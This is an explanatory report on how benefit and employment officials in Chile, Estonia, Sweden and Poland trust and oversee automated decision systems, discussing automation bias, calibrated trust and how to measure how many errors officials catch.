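# Public officials' trust in automated decision systems and its effect on human oversight

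## What trust, reliance and oversight mean in an administrative office

Public agencies in many countries use automated decision systems to run benefits, choose whom to investigate and work out who needs help first. An automated decision system is software that makes an administrative decision, or that produces a score or recommendation for an official to use in making one. Some learn patterns from past cases, but many just apply rules that a programmer took from a statute. *The Automated Welfare State* (Carney, 2023) classes automated decision-making as the branch of artificial intelligence most common in social administration. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Big Data in Public Administration*, section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 already allowed computers to make decisions, as long as an official was responsible for the computer.

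Automated decision systems make mistakes, and governments count on officials to catch them. An official who thinks well of a system may stop checking its outputs closely. She may be right to do so if the system is good, but her opinion of it doesn't show whether it is. What officials say about a system, what they do with its outputs, and whether anyone catches the errors are therefore three separate questions.

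### One claim by two routes

In an invented case, a part-time office cleaner claims a housing allowance. Her employer has filed two months' wages under a single month, so the tax register shows her earning twice as much as she does. She qualifies on her real income but not on the register's figure.

Suppose first that the agency has fully automated the decision. The cleaner fills in a form online. The software takes her wages from the tax register and her household details from the population register, applies the income limit and sends a refusal, perhaps within seconds, without any official opening the file. Officials can still check the process, but they do not review routine claims before the decision. Before launch, they can test the rules on old cases whose answers they know. Once the system is running, they can work through the claims the software cannot finish, for instance because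 two registers disagree about an address. The cleaner's claim is complete, so it will not be among them. After the refusal, an official will see her file only if an auditor samples it or if she complains or appeals.

Now suppose the agency uses decision support, in which the system advises and an official formally decides. The same software retrieves the same wage data but puts a recommendation to refuse on an official's screen. The official can compare the wage figure with the payslips, notice that the claimant's own form gives half the amount, ring the employer, and override the system, that is, depart from its output. She can also click "confirm" and open the next file. Officially, a human checks every case, but whether that happens in practice depends on how many minutes she has, whether the screen shows the payslips or only the recommendation, and whether anything makes her suspicious.

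How much an official can put right also depends on her discretion, the room that law and the organisation leave her to judge a case individually. She has none when checking the cleaner's wages, because there is one correct figure. She has a good deal when awarding a hardship grant or choosing whom to investigate, and errors in those decisions are harder to define. Two careful officials may differ, and a high fraud score is not wrong merely because the claimant turns out to be honest. Frontline officials, the public employees who handle individual cases (the research literature calls them street-level bureaucrats), do this work, and many of them deal with both kinds of question in the same morning.

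### Trust is an attitude, reliance is conduct

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on trust between people, within organisations and in machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or automated agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. An official's trust is therefore the attitude that the system can be depended on, which researchers usually measure by interview or questionnaire. Reliance is the official's behaviour, meaning whether she follows the system's output or departs from it.

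Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, which runs from belief through attitude and intention to behaviour. The official in the housing office believes, from what she has seen so far, that the wage match is nearly always right. This belief leads to an attitude, the feeling that she can depend on the match. She then forms an intention to confirm the next recommendation without opening the payslips, and she acts on it unless something gets in the way. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", and they mention workload, the operator's confidence in her own ability, and the effort of using the automation among the other influences.

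Some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or even as the resulting state of vulnerability. Lee and See argue against this because it would attribute to trust effects that are due to workload or self-confidence. In an office, one official may trust the software and still recalculate every claim because the manual requires it. Another may distrust it but confirm forty recommendations in a morning because each override needs a written justification. Someone who judged them by a questionnaire about trust would expect the first official to miss errors, while someone who read the case log would expect the second to.

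The review's examples come from aviation and shipping. Pilots left an autopilot in control as it crashed their Airbus, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Both crews were on board and so were at risk themselves. In a benefit office, the claimant has the most to lose, while the official risks at most a reprimand and may never learn that anything went wrong. Officials therefore only weakly meet the definition's condition that the truster should stand to lose something, which is a reason to be cautious about applying findings from aviation to them.

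Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often the system is right, both overall and on the type of case at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use the term functional specificity for how finely trust distinguishes one function of a system from another. Suppose the housing software handles 10,000 claims and gets 3% of them wrong. It gets 1% wrong (90 claims) among the 9,000 from people on regular salaries, and 21% wrong (210 claims) among the 1,000 from the self-employed, whose income the registers record badly. An official who trusts the system to be right 97% of the time is correct on average, but she trusts it far too much on claims from the self-employed and slightly too little on the rest.

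Researchers have named several ways reliance can go wrong. Automation bias means following an automated output despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence. An official shows it if she refuses the cleaner despite the payslips in the file, or if she never considers a disability supplement because the software raised no flag. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for it experimentally and described it as overreliance on algorithmic advice in the face of "warning signals" from other sources. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its article on human oversight. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which an official disregards an algorithm's output even when following it would improve her decisions.

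Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches one's prior beliefs or a group stereotype. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment that found adherence based on prior beliefs among Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their intuitive professional judgment, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Officers who rely on their own judgment can reject a faulty recommendation, but they will also reject a sound one if it contradicts a prejudice.

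Applying any of these labels means making a claim about what the right answer was, or at least about what evidence was available. An observer who sees only whether an official confirmed or overrode a recommendation therefore cannot tell whether the official showed automation bias or aversion.

### The suspected chain

The worry about trust and oversight rests on a sequence of four steps, which feed back into one another:

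1. Good experience raises trust. The official sees several hundred recommendations and hardly any look wrong.
2. Trust lowers checking. She opens the payslips in fewer files and spends less time on those she opens.
3. Less checking lets errors pass. Claims like the cleaner's go out with her name on them.
4. Unseen errors leave trust intact. She counts the missed cases as further correct ones, so her experience of the system looks better than its real record, and she checks still less.

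If all four claims hold, oversight weakens over time without anyone deciding that it should. But they are separate empirical claims, and if any one of them is false, this conclusion does not follow.

A system's good performance may not raise officials' trust in it. Officials often cannot tell whether an output was correct, so they judge the system by whether it agrees with their own view, or by a single embarrassing failure that everyone in the office remembers. Even when trust does rise, officials may not check less. A manual can set the number of files they must open, a supervisor can pull cases for a second look, and officials who sign their names to decisions may check out of conscience or fear. Some officials may never have had time to check, so more trust cannot reduce their checking.

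Less checking lets more errors through only if the checks were catching errors. An official who sees only the system's recommendation cannot tell that an employer misfiled the wages, however long she looks at it. If she has cut back only on salaried claims, where 99 outputs in 100 are right, she will miss few additional errors. Some missed errors come to light later, when claimants appeal, auditors sample decisions or newspapers find a case. But a person who was wrongly refused has more reason to complain than one who was overpaid, who benefits from keeping quiet and may not know about the error. An office that learns from complaints alone will therefore have a fairly good idea of the system's mistakes against claimants but know almost nothing about those in their favour.

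Lee and See describe trust as a substitute for supervision where direct observation has become impractical, as it has in a benefit office with thousands of claims a week. An official who rechecks every output of a system that is almost always right has less time for the claims where it often fails. Trust in a reliable system is warranted as long as it rises and falls with the system's reliability. The more serious danger is that the system changes, for example through a new data source or an amended rule, and officials who do not notice go on trusting it as before.

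### Early experiments on monitoring

The idea that steady automation makes the person watching it less attentive comes from aviation psychology. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed.

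For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes under automation, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than those with changing reliability. When the experimenters removed the steering and fuel tasks, leaving only monitoring, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability pattern made no difference.

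Two details matter for an office. First, the study compared steady automation with changing automation, and the steady condition included a routine whose reliability stayed low. Missed failures were therefore associated with constant reliability, which is not quite the same as the good experience that begins the suspected chain. Second, the effect appeared only when people had other work to do. People who only had to monitor did it well, so the lapse looks more like a way of dividing attention than a settled belief that the machine was right. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed the later research in 2010, also favored the attention explanation. They found that complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, and that it affects experts as well as novices.

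A frontline official has competing tasks, as the participants in the experiments did, but her position differs in other ways. A malfunction on a simulated display passes within moments, while a claim file waits until she opens it. She also works with the system for years, with colleagues who talk about it and rules that set out what to check. The experiments make it plausible that officials in such an office would check less, but they cannot show how much less, or whether checking would fall at all where an official must sign for each case.

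### Officials who ignore, defer or combine

In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in the United States and the United Kingdom. The interviews covered three tools, one that applied fixed rules and two that learned from data. Each interview lasted about an hour and included three invented cases that the practitioner talked through. Staff at two of the sites had not yet begun to use the tool in everyday work, so their answers were informed guesses about how they would behave.

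Snow sorted the 13 practitioners by how they said they used the tool, placing two of them in two categories. Five ignored the tool, meaning it had no effect on their decisions. One deferred to it. Nine combined it with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing", after "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling on a good enough decision with limited time and information. One of the nine said he would not take the tool's output "as gospel" but would look into what it raised and discuss it with the family before coming to a conclusion. Others used a score to set priorities, or as a prompt to reopen a case they had meant to close.

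Snow found only one case of deference, and it is a weak one. Early in the interview, the practitioner said that even five warning flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow gave her a case where the tool showed five flags and her own meetings with the child had raised no concerns, she said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects that caution about children explains this better than trust in the software. It would have been clearer evidence of deference if someone had dropped a case against her own judgment because the score was low, but Snow found nobody who did.

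Five conditions separated practitioners who combined the tool's output with their own judgment from those who ignored it. The first group understood what data the tool used, accepted that human judgment has limits, saw some value in the tool, had a chance to suggest changes to it, and found that its outputs broadly matched their experience. Those who ignored the tool tended to show the opposite on each point. One of them had visited a school about a child the tool had flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died. She complained repeatedly that the data were out of date, but saw nothing change. Another practitioner, who had the same tool and the same outdated data, had joined a pilot to improve the data and kept using the tool. People with the same training differed widely in how well they understood a tool, so training did not explain the difference.

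The last of the five conditions is uncomfortable because trust based on agreement does not show that either party is correct. One practitioner was content with the tool because she could predict a family's score from its history, and said "usually I'm right". Seven of the nine combiners also showed what Snow regards as bias in the invented cases. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, a week after staff had taken no action on an almost identical case in which the child was suffering abuse. Several practitioners said they would now be more careful. Snow reads this as recall bias but concedes that she cannot rule out sensible learning from experience. On the more charitable reading, this is a desirable response, because staff checked more after an error came to light.

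The rarity of deference counts somewhat against the suspected chain, since practitioners who ignore a tool or dispute its output are not becoming passive. But Snow relied on practitioners' own accounts and had no record of what they did. At least one practitioner had instructions not to base decisions solely on the tool, which would make deference awkward to admit. The tools were also new, and several practitioners feared that colleagues would start to defer as they got used to them, which is what the chain predicts. Snow also found no evidence that combining tool and judgment gives better decisions than the alternatives, although designers recommend it.

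### Counting the errors that officials catch

Oversight should be judged by the catch rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that officials correct, rather than by what officials say. The catch rate is often low because officials review only some of the decisions and miss some of the errors in those. The housing software described earlier makes 10,000 decisions, of which 300 are wrong. If officials review a random 20%, or 2,000 files, about 60 of those will contain an error. If they correct half of these, they catch 30 of the 300 errors, a rate of 10%. If growing trust then leads them to review only 10% of files, about 30 of those will contain an error and they will catch 15, a rate of 5%.

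The number of errors caught has halved, but the share of wrong decisions that go out has risen only from 2.7% to 2.85%. Nobody in the office would notice the change from the first year to the second unless somebody audited the results.

If officials know where the system is weak, they can use the same hours better than by reviewing files at random. Suppose they cut their reviews to 1,000 files but choose all the self-employed claims, and still spot half the errors in the files they read.

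| Files that officials review | Number of files | Wrong outputs among them | Caught | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all claims, at random | 2,000 | 60 | 30 | 270 |
| 10% of all claims, at random | 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 285 |
| All self-employed claims, no others | 1,000 | 210 | 105 | 195 |

With half the effort, the officials catch three and a half times as many errors as under the original 20% review. Trust in the system has reduced checking, yet oversight has improved because the trust is calibrated to the type of case. However, no one now checks the 9,000 salaried claims, so the office will not find out if their error rate rises from 1% to 5%. Checking a small random sample of them would guard against that.

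Agencies rarely publish a catch rate, because calculating it requires knowing which outputs were wrong. They can easily publish an agreement rate, the share of outputs that officials confirm, but it is weak evidence of how well officials catch errors. Two officials could each confirm 97% of the 10,000 recommendations, with one overriding exactly the 300 wrong ones and the other overriding 300 at random. The second would correct about 9 wrong outputs and spoil about 291 right ones. Even 100% agreement does not show that an official is inattentive, since the system may have made no mistakes that month. An official who sees the recommendation before making up her mind may also be influenced by it, so her agreement would be better evidence if she first decided some of the files without it.

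An identity shows what the figures can and cannot reveal. Every override falls either on a wrong output or on a correct one, so:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly changed

For the perfect official this gives 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.03, and for the random one 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03, which is also 0.03. One known number on the left cannot settle two unknown ones on the right. (The identity is exact for decisions with two possible answers, such as grant or refuse. Where the output is a sum of money, an official may replace one wrong figure with another, and these changes need a term of their own.)

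It does yield a limit, however. No share can be negative, so if the second term is dropped, what remains cannot exceed the override rate, and therefore:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If a system is wrong in 3% of cases and officials override 1% of its outputs, they catch at most a third of the errors, however conscientious they are and whatever they say in interviews. They catch a third only if every output they override is wrong. The same limit applies within a single type of case. Officials who override 1% of the self-employed recommendations, where 21% are wrong, catch fewer than one error in twenty. If the override rate equals or exceeds the error rate, as with the official who overrides at random, the limit is 100% or more and therefore uninformative.

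The weak point is the error rate, which has to be estimated from something other than the officials' own overrides. Successful appeals understate it, since many people whom the agency has wronged never appeal. Carefully re-examining a random sample of files is better. When the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to use the lowest plausible value, because a lower error rate gives a lower minimum for the share of errors that officials miss. For example, if the software is wrong at least 2% of the time and officials override 0.5% of its outputs, they miss at least three errors in four.

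## How benefit officials in Chile, Estonia and Sweden see the systems they operate

### Pension and grant officials in Chile

Chile's Instituto de Previsión Social (IPS) runs the country's public pension system and pays related benefits through more than 140 branch offices. Before a pension reform in 2008, its analysts worked through a daily quota of files, mostly by hand. Software now decides who is eligible, and the analysts handle its output. For *Of rules and trust*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Galdames (2023) interviewed nine officials who work with this software. The thesis examines how being answerable for decisions affects what officials think of algorithms.

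The thesis covers a bonus added to a woman's pension for each child she has borne or adopted, and a death grant worth three minimum-wage payments, which families or funeral homes can claim for funeral costs. The software checks each application against up to 94 conditions, such as income limits, membership of a private pension fund and other benefits that would disqualify the applicant. It uses records from pension funds, insurers, the tax authority and the civil registry, and returns a code for the scheme and amount the applicant is entitled to. The conditions come from pension law and the instructions of the regulator, the Superintendency of Pensions.

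About 70,000 applications reach the back office each month. Grant analysts review the results in batches and look for cases where missing or contradictory records have produced an unclear or wrong code. They compare the records, query the body that supplied them, and can leave an application pending until it replies. They can also accept or reject the code. A branch manager has to sign off each death grant application, and one head of department said that signing without looking would be "a horrible mistake". Branches send doubtful cases to a coordinator, who works out whether the person is entitled and asks the IT Division to load the case into the system by hand.

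Four of the nine interviewees worked at the operative level, three as grant analysts and one as the specialist who maintains the software's rules. The other five were three managers and two heads of department. Galdames expected that the more aware the interviewees were of the chain of people they answered to, the less they would like the algorithms. Officials who expect to answer for a decision should want control over it, and this system gives them little control and makes it hard to see how it works.

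He found the opposite. The interviewees could all trace the chain of command up to the Superintendency and said that auditors watched them constantly. Most understood little about the software beyond the rules it applied, but they favoured using it, mainly because they trusted it.

This counts against the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence for the reverse. Nearly all the officials were aware of the chain and well disposed to the software, so Galdames had no less aware group to compare them with. He accepts that their awareness and their favourable view of the software may be unrelated. Checking eligibility means applying fixed criteria to figures, and people tend to accept algorithms for that kind of work anyway. He tentatively prefers the explanation that regular audits and sign-offs give officials confidence in the whole process, which extends to the software. When he asked about the system,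 some interviewees did say that they trusted their colleagues or the IT Division.

The officials' stated preference for software over manual work should also be interpreted with caution. A head of department said that nobody questions the system any more because there is no longer an alternative. Galdames concedes that it may be too much to say officials prefer a system when they have no other way of doing the job.

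### An "inconsistency" is not an error

The interviewees gave several reasons for considering the software reliable. The specialist who maintains the rules said that auditors had examined it twice a year since 2008 and had never found a problem. Others stressed that the law requires pension funds and registries to send their data every month. Staff who remembered the manual system said it had produced many errors, and a manager described how branches had shared spreadsheets to stop funeral homes from claiming twice for the same death. One analyst liked that the codes condense a complicated personal history into something she could use.

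IPS officials considered a decision right if it was lawful. The software applies criteria that the regulator sets and IPS staff cannot change, so as long as it follows them, it does what a careful official would have to do. This is a sensible way to think about a rule-bound benefit, but only if the software uses the current rules and the records are accurate.

Officials at every level rejected the word "error". One manager explained that when a pension fund sends incorrect data, "It is not an error; it is an inconsistency". Others spoke of anomalies, edge cases or borderline cases. By this usage, the refusal of the office cleaner's housing allowance would be an inconsistency, because the wrong figure came from her employer, though the label makes no difference to her. Officials who call every bad result something else will also find it hard to learn how often the system's outputs are wrong,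 so their trust cannot become better calibrated with experience.

Staff described even the software's own mistakes as borderline cases. A new law had relaxed the conditions for some applicants, but the death grant software still applied the old rules and refused eligible people. Staff noticed such errors and had a procedure for correcting them, so the checking worked to some extent. Galdames does not report how many applicants the software wrongly refused or how many of them staff found.

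Another episode suggests that desk reviews missed problems. The internal audit office, rather than the officials who handled the payments, found that the IPS was still paying benefits that recipients had not collected for months. Staff then asked the Superintendency whether they could suspend the payments, and it agreed that they should. The fault may have been in the payment procedure rather than the eligibility rules, in which case the specialist's claim about a clean audit record could still be true.

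### Who answers for a wrong decision

The interviewees readily named the people they reported to but were much less clear about who would have to explain a wrong decision by the software. They mentioned the pension funds and civil registry that supply the data, the branch managers who sign applications, and the IT Division. The specialist who maintains the rules said the IT Division should have taken the system on but had never understood the rules, so his own unit took it on. One of his colleagues said he was the only person who modified them. Nobody spoke of sanctions unless Galdames asked, and those who answered described suggestions for improvement.

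Galdames calls this blame avoidance and argues that it was compatible with trust. Officials were confident partly because they knew that somebody else had a legal duty to get the data right. This can help oversight, since a pension fund can correct its own records and an analyst at the IPS cannot. But it can also weaken oversight. One analyst said, "We can't be doubting all the data," and an official who thinks the supplier is responsible for accuracy has less reason to look for a wrong figure that raises no alarm.

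The thesis records officials' opinions but does not measure how carefully they checked results. Galdames did not examine case logs, time how long analysts spent on a file or compare their decisions with the right answers. One manager did recall that in the early years analysts relied on the software completely and loaded its results without further analysis, which bears on the suspected link between trust and weaker scrutiny. As the department grew, more people examined the results, and Galdames attributes this more to procedure than to any loss of trust. If he is right, officials can go on trusting a system while the organisation makes them check it more, but the evidence is one person's memory of several years of change.

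The same organisation sets a target of five days for granting a benefit. The specialist said that "we are subordinated to time more than to the eligibility process itself". An analyst who delays an application to query a record therefore makes it harder to meet the target her managers assess her on.

The IPS may be a favourable place to ask about trust. Galdames chose it partly because it had won recognition for the quality of its services. The agency was also taking part in an algorithmic transparency pilot with the software for these two benefits, and he warns that his interviewees may have been more open to transparency measures than their colleagues elsewhere.

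### Benefits and social services in Estonia

Views in Estonia were more divided, and they differed by the kind of work officials did. *Front-Line Public Servants’ Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making* (Huynh, 2025), also a master's thesis, reports interviews with officials in pensions, family benefits, unemployment support, disability services and help for homeless people. Huynh sent more than 900 emails to find participants and conducted the interviews in English. He lists ten participants, eight in Estonia and two in Denmark. Three worked on benefits, one of them as a manager, and a fourth handled both benefits and services. People who answer such an email may well be more interested in automation than those who don't, and the contrast between the two kinds of work rests on very few people in one of them.

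The benefit officials liked that automation had made decisions faster. They now typically take three to five days, whereas five to seven years earlier they took several weeks. One specialist said that a team of 70 handles about 200,000 applications for family benefits a year. That is roughly 2,900 per staff member, or 13 every working day, which would leave little time for each application without software.

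The benefit officials also thought automation was fairer. They understood equality as applying the same rule to everybody, and one said that automated systems "don't care if you are Black or White". A family benefits specialist described his colleagues as "justice fighters", who care more about whether a person is entitled to money than whether she gets it. On this view, software helps because it applies rules without favouritism and makes fewer arithmetic errors. The officials added that written rules make decisions easier to explain, whereas human specialists sometimes struggle to explain theirs.

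Officials in social services also appreciated the software, but for the narrower purpose of looking up a client's address, family and existing benefits, and they wanted it to stay in a supporting role. Huynh asked all his interviewees to rank the values that mattered in their work, then to imagine much more automation and say which of these values it would help or harm. Most of the social services officials expected harm to values such as equality, empathy and their clients' welfare. The benefit officials mostly expected gains, although a manager worried about decisions that nobody could explain, and another interviewee thought that software that couldn't take account of context would make mistakes that people would have to correct. These are reactions to an imagined future, so they are better evidence of the officials' attitudes than of how any current system works.

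### Why the type of task matters

Huynh attributes the difference mainly to how structured the decisions are. Benefit officials apply criteria set out in law to data the state already holds, while service officials deal with people whose needs vary and whose circumstances aren't recorded in any register.

| Task in Estonia | What the software does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| State family allowances | Grants them once parents register a birth | Takes no part in routine grants |
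| Parental benefit | Calculates an offer from state records for the parents to accept | Reviews cases with missing or unusual data |
| Work ability benefit | Produces a preliminary assessment from several databases | Reviews the results on the first of each month and approves or corrects them |
| Transport for disabled people in Tallinn | Retrieves records and makes a preliminary decision | Reviews each case and makes the final decision |
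| Pensions | Very little | Collects, translates and calculates from paper records |
| Housing for homeless people | Displays data from registers | Talks to the client, makes enquiries and decides |

Two rows do not fit a simple split between benefits and services. Transport for disabled people is a social service, but software makes the first decision on it because the criteria are straightforward. Pensions are a benefit with clear rules, but officials still process them by hand because many older applicants prefer to come in person and much of the employment history from the Soviet period exists only on paper, in handwritten Russian. Automation therefore seems to need both a rule that settles which facts count and a register that contains them.

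Decisions about housing for homeless people often depend on details that a simple comparison of income and rent would miss. One specialist gave the example of a client who earns €800 a month and finds a flat for €400. A program that compared only those two figures would classify the flat as affordable, but the deposit and agency fee could bring the first payment to €1,200, which he does not have. If a friend offers him a room without a deposit, the assessment changes again. In disability services, two people with the same diagnosis may need quite different help because one lives in a home without stairs and the other on the fifth floor of a building with no lift, which the official finds out by visiting.

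Professional self-interest may also explain some of the interviewees' wariness of automation. The service specialists feared that more automation would reduce the demand for social workers and favour staff with an IT background. However, all the interviewees said they did not expect software to replace them, and their examples of facts missing from the registers are good reasons for caution regardless of any self-interest.

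Software can miss relevant context even when the rules are clear. The work ability software sometimes stopped a payment when a person's employment contract ended, even though she still ran a business that kept her eligible. It also didn't account for the rule that a payment should continue if a new ground for eligibility begins within 14 days of the old one ending. A programmer could in principle add both rules, but until then officials have to know them and spot the affected cases among everything else they approve on the first of the month.

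### What Estonian officials know about errors

Huynh describes his interviewees' attitude as partial trust. They expected occasional mistakes and thought the benefits of automation worth the risk. The officer for work ability benefits estimated that the system was right in 99% of cases. Two specialists in unemployment services said that a human specialist would give the same "no" as the software about 90% of the time.

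Neither figure measures accuracy, because the 99% includes any errors the officer missed and the 90% measures only agreement between a person and a program.

Huynh also reports a larger body of feedback from a 2025 study by Vihalemm and colleagues. Estonia's Unemployment Insurance Fund uses a machine-learning tool called OTT to estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work within 180 days. Employment consultants rated 93% of its scores accurate, 4% too optimistic and 3% too pessimistic. These ratings are closer to actual conduct than interview answers are, because consultants give them while using the scores in their work.

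But the figure is still an agreement rate, and a consultant who disputes a score has to explain why. She also rates the score before anyone knows whether the client will find a job. Comparing the scores and her own predictions with whether clients had found work 180 days later would show which were more accurate.

Officials who reviewed each result usually found the mistakes themselves. In the largely automated family benefits, staff learned of mistakes from complaints or periodic audits. Once, ten people called within an hour to report the same fault, and staff searched the whole system, found 2,000 similar cases and had to correct them all. Officials praised the software's consistency as fair, but it can also multiply a mistake by applying a faulty rule to everybody. Consistency also makes the mistake easier to trace, because one complaint can lead staff to everyone the rule affected.

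Complaints are much less likely to reveal overpayments. The family benefits staff knew of mothers who were still paid after their children turned three and their entitlement ended. The system flagged some of these cases, but the staff had to find others themselves. They also knew that families move abroad without telling the agency, so they occasionally filtered the data to see whether a child was attending school in Estonia. These searches show that the officials think about errors and look for them where they know the software is weak. Huynh does not report how often they ran such checks or how many wrong payments they found, so it is unclear what share of errors they catch.

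When asked why errors happened, most interviewees blamed people or data, as the Chilean officials had. They said that applicants entered the wrong details, caseworkers chose the wrong form, and registers were out of date. One family benefits specialist said, "They don’t say the system is doing wrong, they say you are doing wrong." An official who expects to be blamed for errors has a motive to check carefully, but she may also be reluctant to report a software fault if she thinks others will treat it as her mistake.

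### Social assistance in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in the far south of Sweden, was the country's first municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, short-term support for people whom other benefits do not cover. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022), a peer-reviewed article on how it did so, draws on eleven interviews between 2017 and 2019 with two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers. It also uses municipal reports and the researchers' own trial of the online application.

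An applicant fills in an online form with her income, rent and other expenses, and books a meeting for the next day with a caseworker who specialises in finding work. They agree on a plan for how she will become self-supporting. A robotic process automation program then carries out the steps a person would otherwise perform on screen. Its developers filmed a caseworker at her job and programmed the software to do the same. It logs into the case management system, copies the details from the form, compares them with information from other agencies and checks that the applicant has a plan. It then makes a decision or prepares one.

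According to municipal reports, the software handled 85% of digital applications at least in part and 30% from start to finish. In that 30%, no caseworker weighed the application before the decision went out. One manager argued that the meeting about work should count as part of the decision. On that view a human contributes to every case, but only before the software has produced a result that could be corrected.

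Caseworkers kept the more difficult work. The program could readily approve claims, but the municipality had not finished automating refusals, which have many possible grounds. A manager acknowledged that an applicant might get a partial refusal when she should have had full approval. Caseworkers therefore reviewed complicated refusals and handled appeals. They also arranged help for applicants who could not work, for instance because of addiction.

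Trelleborg also changed what officials checked about applicants. At first, applicants did not have to prove their income or expenses, though the municipality normally asked every tenth one for documents. "Now we trust the individual," one politician said. Random checks on that scale reach only about a tenth of the applicants who misstate their rent. In May 2019 the municipality began to require certain documents with new applications.

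The municipality reduced checks, and later increased them, as a matter of policy, not because individual caseworkers had come to trust the software. The trust involved was also trust in the applicants. Asking for a rent contract tests whether the claimant told the truth, but not whether the program applied the rules correctly to what she wrote.

The officials who spoke about the program thought it fair for much the same reason as the benefit staff in Estonia. A caseworker said that she and her colleagues were now neutral and could concentrate on the law instead of on applicants who might be "disappointed, angry, or threatening". Her relief is understandable, and the change may well remove some favouritism, but a neutral official can still apply the wrong income limit. A municipal report went further and claimed, "The decisions are correct because they are based on the rules." This is true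 only if the programmers translated the rules correctly, which somebody has to check by testing decisions against the law.

Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen conclude that automation supported the officials' ethical, democratic and professional values as seen from the municipality's side, but they state that they did not investigate whether the decisions were fair and uniform. They interviewed no applicants, and only two of their seven main interviewees were caseworkers. The others had introduced the system or were responsible for it. They report how much the software did, but not how many of its errors anyone corrected.

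Appeals are one way wrong refusals could come to light, and the officials were guarded about helping with them. Staff at the town hall help desk printed the decision and explained how to appeal, but would not write the appeal for the applicant. One said they could not be held responsible if it failed. Until July 2019, applicants could apply online but had to appeal on paper. A person who struggles with official forms may give up rather than appeal.

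Trelleborg's model spread, and in 2017 and 2018 twelve municipalities took part in a project to pass it on. But Swedish municipalities have automated different steps. In some, the software suggests a decision based on the application, while in others it only transfers the online form into the caseworker's system, and she assesses the claim as before. The second arrangement saves typing and still gives her a full view of the case. Whether she checks it more thoroughly depends on how managers use the saved time, which could go to handling more applications or to longer meetings with clients.

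### Highlighted passages in medical certificates

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency has automated a different part of the work, using a tool called SAMU to pick out passages in medical certificates, in which doctors describe a patient's condition for a benefit claim. The caseworker still has to judge whether the certificate supports the claim, so SAMU provides fairly light decision support.

Officials need to check a tool that selects text differently from the systems in Chile or Trelleborg. An official can see a wrong eligibility code on the screen and compare it with the records. When a tool selects text, the most important mistake may be leaving out a sentence, such as a remark near the end of a certificate that the patient can manage only two hours of work a day. A caseworker can find that sentence only by reading the rest of the certificate, which she might be tempted to skip when she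 has such a tool.

An agency would therefore learn little by asking caseworkers whether they find the selected passages accurate, because every passage could be relevant while an important one was missing. To find out whether staff still catch such omissions, the agency could give some of them a sample of certificates with no passages selected and compare their decisions with those of colleagues who used the tool on the same certificates. A doctor or senior official could then settle the cases on which the two groups disagreed.

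## Jobseeker profiling in Poland and Sweden

Studies of benefit officials in Chile, Estonia and Trelleborg record what the officials thought of their software but not how often they overruled it. A count of this exists for Poland, where job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories. Employment officers accepted the result almost every time. Sweden's Public Employment Service introduced a comparable tool in 2020 and has published error rates for it. Trust is one possible reason why officials so rarely overrule a system, and the two cases allow a comparison with some other possible reasons.

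### How Polish job centres scored the unemployed

Poland's public employment service runs job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. They have never had enough money to help everyone registered with them. In 2011, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people received any training, subsidised work or similar support. The Ministry of Labour wanted more control over who received it, and in 2014 a new law required job centres to give each person a "profile of assistance" when they registered. A profile was the range of help suited to the person's needs, according to the wording quoted in a Polish Constitutional Tribunal document.

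The law did not specify how officers should assess those needs, so the ministry supplied a 24-question questionnaire. The software filled in eight answers from the person's registration, including age, sex and length of unemployment. The officer entered the other sixteen during an interview, choosing from fixed lists. For example, the officer asked about the main obstacle to finding work and had to match the person's answer to one of 22 options.

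The software then gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points. More points meant the person would be harder to place in a job. It counted the points towards one of two totals, one for how far the person was from the labour market and one for how ready they were to take up work, and multiplied the totals by set coefficients. Finally, it compared the results with fixed boundaries and showed the officer a category, which she could accept or change. The shares in the table come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the system's abolition.

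| Category | Whom it was meant for | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People likely to find work quickly | 2–5% | Job placement, and a few other services if the officer could justify them |
| II | People who lacked skills or education but had prospects | About two thirds | The full range, with penalties for not cooperating |
| III | People with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction | About 30% | Special programmes that few offices offered |

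The third category therefore had the greatest consequences for the people placed in it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of the unemployed were formally excluded from most labour market programmes because the tool had classed them as lacking "employment potential".

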